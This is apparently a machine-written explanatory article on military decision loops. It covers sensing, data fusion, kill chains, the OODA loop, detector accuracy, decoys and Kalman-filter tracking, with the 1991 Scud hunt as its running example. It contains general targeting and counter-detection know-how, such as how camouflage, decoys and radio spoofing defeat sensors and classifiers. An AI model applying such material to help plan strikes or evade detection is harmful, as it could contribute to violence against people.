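# Sensing, modelling, compute and actuation in military decision loops

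## What a military decision loop is made of

A military decision loop is the cycle in which a force senses its surroundings, interprets the information, decides, acts, and then senses the result. Commanders ran such loops with scouts, couriers and flags long before radar. Today software, and increasingly artificial intelligence (AI), does part of the work at every stage. It picks vehicles out of images, predicts where they will go, matches weapons to targets and steers drones.

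One way to describe a military decision loop is as four layers: sensing, modelling, compute and actuation. This description has no single author and condenses several older schemes, which armed forces and defence analysts drew up for different purposes and which do not quite agree.

### A launcher that stops, fires and drives off

A truck carrying a ballistic missile drives from its hiding place to open ground and stops. The crew raise the missile, fire it, pack up and drive away. A force that wants to destroy the truck has to detect it, identify it, decide to strike and get a weapon to the spot while the truck is still there.

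The United States and its allies faced this problem in 1991 with Iraq's Scud missiles. American planners knew of some 30 fixed launch sites, the journalist Rick Atkinson recalled in Frontline's *Atkinson on the scuds*, but the Iraqis never used them. They fired from trucks instead, across a large area of western Iraq. Based on Soviet operating procedure, the planners expected a crew to need half an hour to pack up after firing, which would leave time for satellites to detect the heat of the launch and for aircraft to reach the spot. But according to Time's *Iraq*, the Iraqi crews cut corners and were leaving in as little as six minutes.

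The coalition's chain was slower than that. Word of a launch went to the air command centre in Riyadh, then to a radar aircraft, then to a strike aircraft circling in the area. The National Interest's *What the Great Scud Hunt Tells About a War With North Korea* puts the relay at thirty minutes or more, so a pilot received the coordinates at least twenty-four minutes after a quick crew had left the launch site. About half the weapons that aircraft released in the hunt were aimed at places where a launcher might be hiding, such as road bridges.

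The Iraqi crews had also cut their setup time from two hours to half an hour. The standard case here is therefore a launcher that needs thirty minutes to set up and six to leave. A hunting force has thirty-six minutes if it detects the truck as it stops, but only six if it first detects the flash of the launch. Eight years later, in the air war over Kosovo, American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft sent images to analysts in California, who forwarded them to an operations centre in Italy, which decided whether to strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) reports that the best runs took twelve minutes. At that pace, a force that detected the standard launcher as it stopped could strike it during setup, but one that first detected the flash would be too late.

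### The four layers

The sensing layer collects signals about the world and detects objects in them. Its input is energy, such as light, heat, sound, radio emissions or radar echoes. Its output is a detection, which in the launcher case might be "something very hot, at this position, at this time, probably a missile launch".

Modelling combines detections with what the force already believes, including maps, its own positions, its orders and the enemy's habits. It produces an estimate of the situation, a forecast and a proposed action. The estimate contains a track for each object, which is a maintained estimate of its position, movement and identity. For the launcher, a useful output would be that it is a Scud truck, that it will be gone within six minutes, probably towards the culverts to the north, and that the nearest armed aircraft is four minutes away. Planners assumed the Iraqi crews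 would take half an hour to leave. That was a modelling error, and the forecast could be wrong by a factor of five even when a satellite had detected the launch correctly.

Compute is the layer of processors, software platforms and communication links on which the other layers run. It takes in data and requests, processes them and delivers them, sometimes late or damaged. A radio link, for example, determines who in a force receives information and when, but adds no information of its own.

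Actuation is the layer that changes the world, and it consists of weapons, jammers, vehicles and the units that use them. They carry out an order with a target, and the result may be a wrecked truck, a silenced radio or a crater in empty desert. The sensing layer can then detect that change.

A person or a machine may fill any part of any layer. A scout with binoculars does sensing, a staff officer with a map does modelling, and a courier on a motorcycle is a communication link. Modern forces already mix people and machines thoroughly. Todd Harrison's *Battle Networks and the Future Force* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2021) notes that virtually all engagements beyond visual range use computer-assisted decisions. A fighter's radar picks up a distant aircraft, its computer compares the signature with a database, and the cockpit display shows a type and a label of friend,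 foe or non-combatant. The pilot can fire on that information alone. Some of the guns that defend ships against incoming missiles have to react too fast for anyone to approve each shot. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a loop is automated without asking which parts of it are.

### Closed loops, open loops and command

A closed loop uses the sensed result of an action to correct the next one. An open loop acts without this feedback. A heater on a timer is an open loop because it runs for an hour whatever the room's temperature. Adding a thermostat closes the loop. The terms come from control engineering, and some theorists have used them to build formal models of command.

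In the launcher case, firing a missile at a set of coordinates without observing the result is an open loop. The loop is closed if a drone stays overhead, shows the truck driving away unharmed, and the next weapon is aimed at the truck's new position. Much of the bombing of suspected hiding places in 1991 must have been nearly open-loop, since an observer could learn little from a collapsed bridge about whether a launcher had ever been under it. Loops also sit inside one another. A homing missile may correct its steering many times a second during a strike that takes minutes, and that strike is part of a campaign that staffs review over days. The steering loop can work perfectly while the missile homes in on the wrong vehicle.

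Command and control (C2) is the authority over forces and the arrangements by which commanders exercise it. The US National Academies describe it as decision-making and direction by a properly designated commander, with computers and communications in support. C2 governs how the four layers are used and is not itself a fifth layer. Suppose two air forces have identical satellites, software and aircraft, but one requires a general's approval for every attack on a launcher, while the other lets any pilot who has identified a launcher attack it. They will get very different results in those six minutes, including different mistakes.

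### One attack, step by step

The kill chain is the sequence of steps in a single attack: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It began with a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, who told a symposium in October 1996 that within decades it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the line became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* now makes the six steps standard procedure for targets that turn up outside the day's planned strikes.

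Finding the launcher means detecting something that might be a target, so a commander must first have said what to look for. To fix it, operators point more sensors at it, confirm what it is and get a position accurate enough to hit. They also estimate how long it will stay vulnerable, which planners got wrong in 1991. They then track it continuously, and if they lose it, they have to fix it again and possibly find it again.

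In the target step, staff choose the effect they want and the weapon to produce it. They estimate the likely harm to civilians and their property, check the attack against the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when a force may use its weapons), the law of war and the list of places that nobody may strike, and obtain approval. The U.S. Air Force warns that this can be the longest step because it has so many requirements. The engage step involves confirming that the target is hostile and sending the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. The assess step involves collecting evidence of what the attack did, which is called battle damage assessment.

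That last step can continue after the fighting ends. To fully count the Serb armour and artillery that NATO aircraft destroyed in 1999, experts had to visit the sites and check whether a bomb had hit a vehicle or a decoy, and whether the Serbs had dragged the wreck away.

The steps in the chain can overlap or happen in a different order. An armed drone that comes across the launcher may find and fix it almost at once, then strike without lengthy coordination. Staff can compare weapons and check restrictions while other operators are still tracking the launcher. Analysts can also work backwards through part of the chain, replaying recorded sensor data to trace a launcher to the base it came from, where there may be more launchers.

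The kill chain describes an attack as a sequence of steps, and the four layers are the people and equipment that carry out those steps. Every attack draws on the same layers, so one overloaded link can delay dozens of kill chains at once. However fast a kill chain runs, it doesn't close the loop if it stops at "engage", because the results of the attack don't feed into the next decision.

### Boyd's loop, as taught and as drawn

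The best-known description of the cycle is the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist, was using the phrase by the mid-1970s. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was still describing a straight sequence of four steps in 1989.

Most people learn the military decision loop as a circle. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, gives the standard version. A commander gathers information about the enemy, the surroundings and their own force, forms estimates and judgments, and builds them into a coherent mental image. The commander then decides, acts on the decision and watches the results, which starts the loop again. The lesson drawn from this is that the faster side gains a little with each cycle, because the slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already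 passed.

Boyd's own drawing has more connections than the circle. *The OODA Loop and Lean* dates it to 28 June 1995, about two decades after he first used the term. In the version printed in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, orientation consists of five things that all act on one another: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information, and a process of analysis and synthesis. Arrows run from observation through orientation to decision and action, as in the circle, but two more, labelled "implicit guidance and control", run directly from orientation to observation and to action. Feedback returns to observation from both decision and action. Boyd also called a decision a hypothesis and an action a test of it.

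In the launcher case, suppose a force believes that Scud crews take half an hour to leave. In the circle, that belief is an input at step two. The extra arrows in Boyd's sketch show it also affecting where the force points its sensors and how long it keeps looking, which strike options seem fast enough to consider, and what a pilot does on arriving over an empty site. The direct arrow from orientation to action covers the pilot who knows the commander's aim, recognises a launcher and attacks without waiting for a message. In the four-layer model, modelling therefore directs sensing as well as following it, because what a force expects to see governs much of what it collects.

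The circle has drawn heavy criticism. Jim Storr, a British officer quoted at length in Richards's *Boyd's OODA Loop* (2020), calculated that an army division's loop should last at least 36 hours, because planning takes at least 12 hours and execution about 24. Yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr argued that observation, orientation and action go on all the time, while decisions come only occasionally, and he concluded that "There is no OODA loop." Richards, a longtime interpreter of Boyd, accepts the objection to the circle but holds that it doesn't apply to the 1995 sketch, because most action there flows directly from orientation without a formal decision. *Perspectives looped back in*, published in Armed Forces Journal, takes the middle view that the steps do follow one another, but none has to end before the next begins.

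Storr's point is a sound objection to timing a headquarters and calling the result its loop, but a weaker objection to the idea that a force corrects itself from what it observes. Richards goes a little too far when he writes that Boyd never claimed a decisive advantage for the faster loop. In a passage that Richards himself quotes, Boyd came closest to defining what it means to operate inside an opponent's loop when he described acting "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity", which includes speed as one of three elements. Readers tend to remember the Marine Corps chapter for its discussion of tempo, but it also states that the aim is "meaningful action" and that patience is sometimes right.

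*Coming Full Circle with Boyd's OODA Loop Ideas* (Angerman, 2004) reviews writing on the loop from 1976 to 2003 and finds that it split into two traditions, one about competition between opponents and the other about information processing, and that the loop was increasingly used in technical settings. Layered models of military systems come mostly from the information-processing tradition. They show clearly where data goes, but they make it easy to forget that the enemy is trying to corrupt it.

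### How other schemes divide the same loop

Three recent American schemes cover roughly the same ground as the four layers. The CSIS paper identifies five elements of a battle network, meaning the sensors, links, processors, decision-makers and weapons that together carry out kill chains. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) uses three functions: sense, make sense and act. That strategy is about connecting the American services' forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, describes four "grids", one of which is command, control, communications and intelligence (C3I).

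| Four layers | Battle network elements | Pentagon functions | Grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Sensor | Sense | Sensor |
| Modelling | Processing (the analysis); decision | Make sense; the deciding part of "act" | C3I |
| Compute | Communications; processing (the machines) | No function of its own; supports all three | C3I |
| Actuation | Effects | Largely outside the scheme | Effects |
| No separate layer | None | None | Sustainment and regeneration |

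The rows correspond only roughly. The Pentagon's "act" is the term most likely to mislead, because it means making decisions and passing them on. The physical strike, which most readers would expect under that heading, hardly appears. The Pentagon's "sense" is also broader than the sensing layer, since it includes correlating and processing data from many sources.

CSIS treats communications and the decision as separate elements, whereas the four layers merge communications with processing and the decision with modelling. Separating communications from processing is useful because a faster processor does not repair a jammed radio link, nor does a better link help an analyst with ten thousand unread images. Harrison calls the decision perhaps the most important part of the network and, for many missions, the slowest. Filing it under modelling makes it easy to overlook approval time. If software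 proposes a strike in two seconds but approval takes ten minutes, the loop still takes more than ten minutes. The standard launcher leaves six minutes after firing, so it would be gone before the strike was approved.

The CNAS scheme also fails to separate communications from the decision, since it puts both in C3I. Its fourth grid, sustainment and regeneration, adds the supplies, repairs and replacements that the other grids need to keep working, whereas the four-layer division treats a stock of missiles simply as part of actuation. The four-layer division does separate the quality of an interpretation from the machinery that carries it. AI makes that distinction more pressing, since a good model is useless to a unit that cannot run it or reach it. The division works as long as its users keep asking who decides within the modelling layer, and whether a problem in the compute layer lies in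 the processor or the link.

All of these schemes have a long history. In 1958 the US Air Force began operating SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Radars sent data over telephone lines to very large computers, which built up tracks of approaching aircraft. Operators at screens assigned interceptors, and the system sent steering instructions to them. SAGE thus combined sensing, modelling, compute and actuation, and it was called "semi-automatic" because it deliberately kept people in the loop. From the late 1970s Soviet military writers, most famously Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, described a reconnaissance-strike complex that would join long-range sensors to precision missiles through automated command. American officers and officials took up related ideas in the 1990s as network-centric warfare, which Alberts, Garstka and Stein, in *Network Centric Warfare* (1999), defined as gaining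 combat power "by networking sensors, decision makers, and shooters". They acknowledged that it was then more "a state of mind than a concrete reality". It was still some way from reality in 2021, when, as CSIS noted, the Air Force's two newest fighters could not communicate directly and a U-2 had to carry a payload to connect them.

That record of slow progress raises the first of two questions about the loop, which is whether improving one layer helps before all the layers close. General John Jumper, who ran the Air Force's Air Combat Command, said of sensors bought for their own sake that "no target ever died in the collection process." Richards cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle's finding that since 1900 the technologically superior side has won only about half the time. That measure is crude, since it lumps together very different wars and kinds of technology, but it gives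 reason to doubt that a better component will win by itself.

The other question is how automating the layers affects command. The Department of Defense expects AI to create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", meaning permissions given in advance that take effect when certain conditions occur. A commander who signs such an authority for mobile launchers makes the decision days before any truck stops, and about a truck nobody has yet seen. CNAS wants battle networks that work at close to machine speed. Others, including Raska (2025) in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, fear that such speed would leave too little time for orientation. With six minutes available, human approval can be a real judgment, a formality or the reason the launcher gets away, depending on what the other layers have done by the time the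 question reaches a person.

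## Sensing: how targets are detected and mistaken

A sensor has to pick out a launcher from the other traffic on the road before anyone can approve a strike on it. Nearly all of that traffic is harmless, which causes many of the problems in the sensing layer.

### From signal to detection

Sensors are either active or passive. An active sensor, such as a radar, sends out energy and measures what bounces back, which gives an object's position, size and movement. A passive sensor, such as a camera, only collects energy that the object gives off or reflects, so it is harder to notice. CSIS points out that an enemy can pick up an active sensor's emissions and learn where the sensor is and how its operators are using it.

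| Sensor | What it measures | What it can reveal about a launcher | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar (active) | Reflected radio waves | Position, size and movement, at night and through cloud | Parking under a bridge or among other large metal objects |
| Infrared camera (passive) | Heat | A warm engine, the crew, the flash of a launch | A cold engine, warm ground, thick cloud |
| Optical camera (passive) | Visible light | Shape, colour and markings in fine detail | Darkness, cloud, smoke, netting |
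| Radio-frequency receiver (passive) | Radio and radar transmissions | That a transmitter is on, roughly where, and often what type | A crew that stays off the radio |

Drones often carry infrared cameras because these cameras work in the dark (*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, 2026).

A sensor also has to be pointing at the right place at the right time. Ground sensors cover a small area around them. Aircraft can watch a much larger area for hours, until weather, fuel or enemy air defences force them to leave. Radar satellites avoid those limits, but a satellite in low orbit is always moving relative to the ground, so it gets only a brief look at any one spot. The time between one look and the next is called the revisit time.

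If a satellite passes over a desert road every six hours and the standard launcher is in the open for 36 minutes, the chance that a pass falls within that time is 36 in 360, or 10%. Ten evenly spaced satellites would guarantee one pass, though it might come only in the last few seconds. It would take sixty to guarantee a pass in the six minutes after firing. The satellites that detected Scud launches in 1991 avoided this problem because they were in a much higher orbit and could observe the whole region continuously, but from that height they could detect the heat of a launch but not a parked truck.

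A camera outputs a grid of numbers, and an analyst or a program has to identify and locate any targets in it. The program is usually a neural network. Developers train it on many images in which people have drawn and labelled boxes around objects, adjusting the network's internal values until its own boxes and labels match. Given a new image, the network produces boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1, such as "launcher, 0.83". Operators set a threshold, and the software discards any detection that scores below it. A lower threshold catches more launchers but also mistakes more other vehicles, such as milk lorries, for launchers. The score is useful for ranking detections, but 0.83 doesn't mean an 83% chance of a launcher unless someone has checked the scores against what was actually there in similar conditions.

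Live video adds its own problems, as Project Maven found in Somalia. The Pentagon set up Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about Maven, described its first algorithms to Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). They judged each frame separately, so the marks flickered as the software detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next. They also flagged everything, and the analysts soon stopped using them. Maven then sent someone to work alongside the analysts and adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a coloured blob, which might cover a weapon on the person's shoulder. Eventually an algorithm picked out someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had spotted.

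### Twenty launchers among ten thousand vehicles

Suppose a region holds 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. A detector finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It flags 18 launchers and about 100 of the other 9,980 vehicles, so only about 15% of its roughly 118 alarms are right. Most of the alarms are false even when the detector works as designed, because launchers are so rare that a small error rate on other vehicles produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

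Odds make it easier to extend the calculation to a second sensor. Before any alarm, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. A launcher is 90 times as likely as another vehicle to set off the detector (90% against 1%), so an alarm raises the odds to 90 to 499, which is a probability of 15%, as before. If a second sensor of the same quality makes its mistakes independently of the first, and only vehicles that both sensors flag are counted, the odds rise 90 times again, to 8,100 to 499. About 94% of the vehicles counted are then launchers.

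| Arrangement | Launchers flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Two independent sensors, either one is enough | 20 | 199 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors, both must agree | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| Both must agree, but ten ordinary vehicles always fool both | 16 | 11 | 60% |
| Both must agree, and the enemy adds 20 decoys | 16 | 17 | 48.5% |

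Requiring both sensors to agree makes the force miss about four launchers instead of two. The reduction in false alarms depends heavily on the sensors making independent mistakes. If just ten of the 10,000 vehicles, say fuel tankers of about the right length, fool both sensors every time, the share of correct alarms drops to 60%. If the second sensor repeats all of the first one's mistakes, it adds nothing. Two cameras on one drone will often fail together, and so will two detectors trained on the same pictures. A second sensor helps most when it measures something different. A well-painted plywood truck may fool a camera, but it lacks the heat of an engine and gives a weak radar echo, unless its builders add a heater and some metal.

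In the last row, both sensors flag a decoy as readily as a real launcher, so about 16 of the 20 decoys pass both tests, and just under half of the alarms are correct. With a single sensor, the same decoys would have lowered the share of correct alarms only from 15% to 13%. Decoys therefore do the most harm to a force whose sensors were reliable before the decoys were introduced.

Narrowing the search can help about as much as adding a second sensor. If intelligence places all 20 launchers among 200 vehicles near one town, the single detector gives 18 correct alarms and about two false ones, so 91% of its alarms are correct. If the intelligence is wrong and the launchers are elsewhere, the detector will miss them all and any alarms it gives will be false.

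### How accurate the software is

The best-known figures for military image recognition are now dated. A week into its first combat trials, at the end of 2017, Maven's algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In a comparison Bloomberg published in 2024, as summarised by Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow.

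The snow result fits Manson's account of the start of the war in Ukraine. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, she recalls that Maven's algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks in early 2022. The Americans collected more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight on the long Russian column outside Kyiv, and the software began to find things. So a single accuracy figure can go out of date within days. Figures like 84% and 60% also leave out the false-alarm rate, which is needed to work out what share of alarms are correct.

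Two European tests from 2026 are more informative, although they cover publicly available detectors that no armed force is known to use. Both report average precision, which is a score from 0 to 100 but not a percentage of correct answers. The score rises when a detector finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws its boxes more accurately.

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway. The footage was new and private, so no detector could have trained on it. The detectors only had to mark people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a van. The best one scored 29.3. On objects filmed from the air that covered less than 32 by 32 pixels, none got above 10 on a stricter version of the score. Extra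 training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities raised the best detector's score on aerial images from 18.7 to 25.8, but lowered it on ground-level images from 29.7 to 21.9.

These scores probably understate how useful the detectors would be. The detectors sometimes lost marks for drawing a box around a tank that left out its gun barrel, which would hardly matter to someone checking whether a tank is there. Their weakness on small objects matters more, because a truck appears small in images from a drone flying high enough to stay safe. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need to train detectors on real military images, which are scarce.

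A detector trained on images of military vehicles can still perform much worse when the vehicles are camouflaged. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. It scored 86.6 on new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage lowered the score most, followed by netting. Multi-spectral covers, which armies use against several kinds of sensor at once, lowered it by only about 11 points, but the test used ordinary photographs and so could not measure the covers' effect on infrared or radar sensors.

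Stein and colleagues then used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures, and the score on real camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9. Drawing black bars across the pictures instead raised it to 62.6, so much of the problem was that the detector had never had to recognise a vehicle from only part of it. Most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was plainly visible, so the detector's main difficulty was telling one type from another. Finding a camouflaged vehicle in a wood from the air is a different and probably harder task.

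Bad weather can also make a detector miss more targets without alerting an operator who judges it by its false alarms. In *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), detectors missed a larger share of targets in simulated snow (up 15.8 percentage points) and fog (up 12.7), while the share of alarms that were false hardly changed. The targets were small drones, so these figures won't apply to trucks.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls this general weakness brittleness, meaning that performance drops quickly outside the conditions in the training data, sometimes because of changes that a person would think irrelevant. For vehicles in aerial images, *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists lighting, camera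 angle, resolution and road layout among the causes. Testing can hide the weakness. In an example from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, developers train a system on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. As they keep tuning it to do well there, it gets worse in other landscapes it was trained on.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its models tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". By 2025 it had accredited two imagery models under formal criteria, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Accreditation under formal criteria is better evidence than a demonstration, but it is little evidence of how a model performs in snow unless the evaluators tested it in snow.

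There is little evidence from the field, and it is not encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the US military introduced AI into its targeting there, and no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. This doesn't prove that the AI caused the rise, since the number and type of strikes can change for other reasons. But it is evidence against the claim that better recognition was already protecting civilians.

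### Decoys, camouflage and false signals

In 1991 Iraqi crews defeated American sensors mostly by moving. A force can also interfere with detection itself. Camouflage hides a real object, a decoy imitates one, and spoofing sends a false signal, such as a radio call from a unit that isn't there. An adversarial input is a pattern computed to exploit a particular classifier. It may look to a person like a patch of odd paint, but it changes the classifier's output from "launcher" to "bus". Designing one usually requires access to the classifier or a similar one, and the pattern has to keep working despite dirt, distance and changing light.

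One documented case of spoofing needed only a radio. In January 2025, Édouard Maurin was working in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, and his side did not know who held a trench that its men were due to occupy the next day. By his account in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026), he pretended to be in the trench and called for help on a channel that the Russians were listening to. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check the trench, along with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner. The Russian receivers had worked correctly, but the message they picked up was false, and the Ukrainians learned from the reaction who held the trench.

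Russia uses decoys on a much larger scale. Since 2024 it has sent unarmed drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, alongside its armed Shahed-type drones. Each decoy carries a Luneburg lens, a ball that reflects radar waves back to their source and makes the small drone look like a larger aircraft on radar. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms, the same ratio as in the last row of the table above. The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy therefore spends at least 50 times what the decoy cost. This is one reason Ukraine developed interceptor drones that cost about $2,500.

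The United States also uses decoys such as the ADM-160 MALD, which is launched from the air and makes enemy radars track aircraft that don't exist. Griessel (2026) describes it in *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets*. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that the US Army now plans to make deception a primary task for its uncrewed vehicles.

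It is less certain how well deception works against software. Maurin wants armies to aim it at the enemy's whole automated chain of sensing and classification, though he now runs a company that makes decoys and so has an interest in the answer. He says he saw people react to his fake call, but he proposes the effect on automated classifiers without having observed it. He also accepts that a classifier will learn to label a fake signature once it has trained on confirmed examples. If so, a new decoy would work best in its first weeks, and the side that examines wreckage and retrains faster would gain. A decoy that fails can still take up some of an analyst's time. Similarly, according to CSIS (2021), attacks on battle networks can have significant effects even when they only partly succeed.

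### Whether the battlefield has become transparent

Many soldiers and analysts now say that sensors have made the battlefield transparent, so that nothing can move without the enemy noticing. Husain (2021), who headed an AI company, made an early and enthusiastic version of this claim in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*. He expected millions of sensors in space, in the air, on land and at sea to feed AI systems that no human could match. As an early sign of this, he cited a Russian test in which 80 drones flew over Syria at once. The Russian defence minister, praising his own army, said afterwards that his forces had seen "all the targets".

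Maven's current version, the Maven Smart System, takes in about 179 data streams, according to Manson. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces using the system struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran and 13,000 within a month. Even Maurin, who works on deception, assumes that concealment alone no longer protects moving troops.

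The number of targets struck doesn't show how many the sensors missed. O'Connor notes that nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Some of the weapons Iran used may be new, and former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as designed. Still, a force that could detect everything would have found it easier to stop the attacks.

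American officials say in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) that the information environment is "much less transparent" than it used to be and that AI will make it worse. Their complaint differs somewhat from that of other critics, since it concerns what people can believe as well as what a drone can film.

The claim holds up best for large objects moving in the open, such as the column outside Kyiv. It is much weaker when the task is to identify an object, tell which side it belongs to or predict what it is about to do. At Pokrovsk, the Ukrainians had a drone with a thermal camera hovering over a trench but still had to fake a radio call to find out which army was in it.

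## Modelling: from detections to a picture, a forecast and a plan

A detection covers one place at one moment. To strike a truck-mounted launcher, a force also has to know whether this is the same truck as in the last image, where it will be when a weapon arrives, and which weapon to send. The modelling layer is used to work these out.

### Fusing detections into a track

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of a radar that detects a vehicle moving at 45 miles an hour and a camera that detects one in about the same place moving at 38. The two sensors probably measured one vehicle at slightly different times and from different angles, but they may have measured two. Software that combines the detections can lose a vehicle by merging two into one, or add one that doesn't exist by counting the same vehicle twice.

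Fusion software usually compares the new detection with the position it predicted for the track. If the gap is no bigger than ordinary error would produce, it assigns the detection to that track and updates the estimate. The standard way to do the update is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The new estimate falls between the prediction and the measurement, closer to whichever is less uncertain. For a position along a road, the update is:

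K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x + K(z − x)

new variance = (1 − K)P

Here x is the predicted position and z is the measured one, with variances P and R (the square of the typical error in each). The gain, K, is how far the estimate moves from the prediction toward the measurement, as a fraction of the gap between them.

Suppose a launcher was at the 10 km mark six minutes ago, give or take 1 km, and heading north at about 50 km/h. It should now be near the 15 km mark. The old position had a variance of 1 and uncertainty about the speed adds 3, so the prediction's variance, P, is 4, a typical error of about 2 km. A radar then measures the launcher at the 17 km mark, give or take 1 km, so the measurement's variance, R, is 1. K is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, so the estimate moves 80% of the way from 15 to 17, to 16.6. Its variance falls to 0.8, a typical error of 0.9 km, which is smaller than that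 of either the prediction or the radar alone. If the radar's typical error had been 4 km, K would have been 0.2 and the estimate would have moved only to 15.4.

The software also uses these numbers to decide which detections belong to the track. P and R add up to 5, so the typical gap between prediction and measurement is about 2.2 km. A detection at the 25 km mark is more than four times that far from the prediction and is almost certainly another vehicle. Detections at 14 and 17 would both fit, so the software has to pick one or keep both. In heavy traffic it will sometimes pick wrongly. Two trucks that pass under the same bridge can have their labels swapped, and an accurate strike will then hit the wrong truck.

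An overconfident filter gives too little weight to new reports. If programmers assume that trucks hold a steady speed, the filter might work with a P of 0.25 instead of 4. K then drops to 0.2, and the track continues up the road for some time after the truck has turned off it, much as Boyd thought a fixed orientation could blunt new information. Double counting also makes the filter overconfident. If the good radar's report reaches the software through two headquarters, and nobody has marked the copies as one report, the stated error shrinks from 0.9 km to 0.7 km, although the second copy adds no information.

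### How tracks and databases go out of date

When the detections stop, the filter can only predict. A launcher driving at 50 km/h in an unknown direction may be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed times the time since the last detection, so the circle's area grows with the square of that time. The table below assumes one ordinary vehicle per square kilometre and reuses the detector from the previous section, which flags 90% of launchers and 1% of everything else.

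| Time since last detection | Radius | Area to search | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.8 km | 2 km² | 0.02 | 98% |
| 6 minutes | 5 km | 79 km² | 0.8 | 53% |
| 12 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 3.1 | 22% |
| 30 minutes | 25 km | 1,963 km² | 20 | 4% |

A late search is slower and less reliable, even with the same detector. Maps can greatly reduce the area to search. If the truck has to stay on one road and could have gone either way, after twelve minutes there are 20 km of road to check instead of 314 square kilometres of desert.

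Records of fixed sites go out of date when a building's use changes, such as when a barracks closes and a clinic moves in, even though its coordinates can stay correct for decades. By contrast, a track's uncertainty grows by a known amount every minute, so software can fade it on the screen or drop it. A database entry has no such number unless someone records when an analyst last checked it, so an entry from ten years ago can look the same as one from yesterday. If 3% of sites change their use each year and nobody reviews the list, about 26% of the entries are wrong after ten years. A new satellite photograph may not show the change, since a roof looks much the same over a barracks and a clinic. Old site data became a public issue after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

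### Forecasting

The simplest forecast is that an object will keep its current speed and direction. British fighter controllers relied on this forecast in the Second World War when they used a method called the Tizzy angle. They assumed that the fighter and the bomber flew at the same speed, so that their paths formed the equal sides of a triangle. The controller told the pilot to fly at the same angle to the line between the two aircraft as the bomber, so that they would meet at the triangle's tip. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) credits the method with raising the interception rate to about 90% when the controllers knew the bomber's altitude.

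A bomber on its way to a city has little reason to turn, but a launcher crew that has just fired wants to hide, so a useful forecast has to include where such crews tend to go. Suppose the launcher left twelve minutes ago and a drone has time to search 30 square kilometres. With no forecast, the drone has roughly a 10% chance of searching the right place. If crews have driven to one culvert after 60% of past launches, sending the drone there raises the chance to 60%. If the crews then notice the drone and change their habits, the chance falls well below 10%, because the drone is still going to the culvert.

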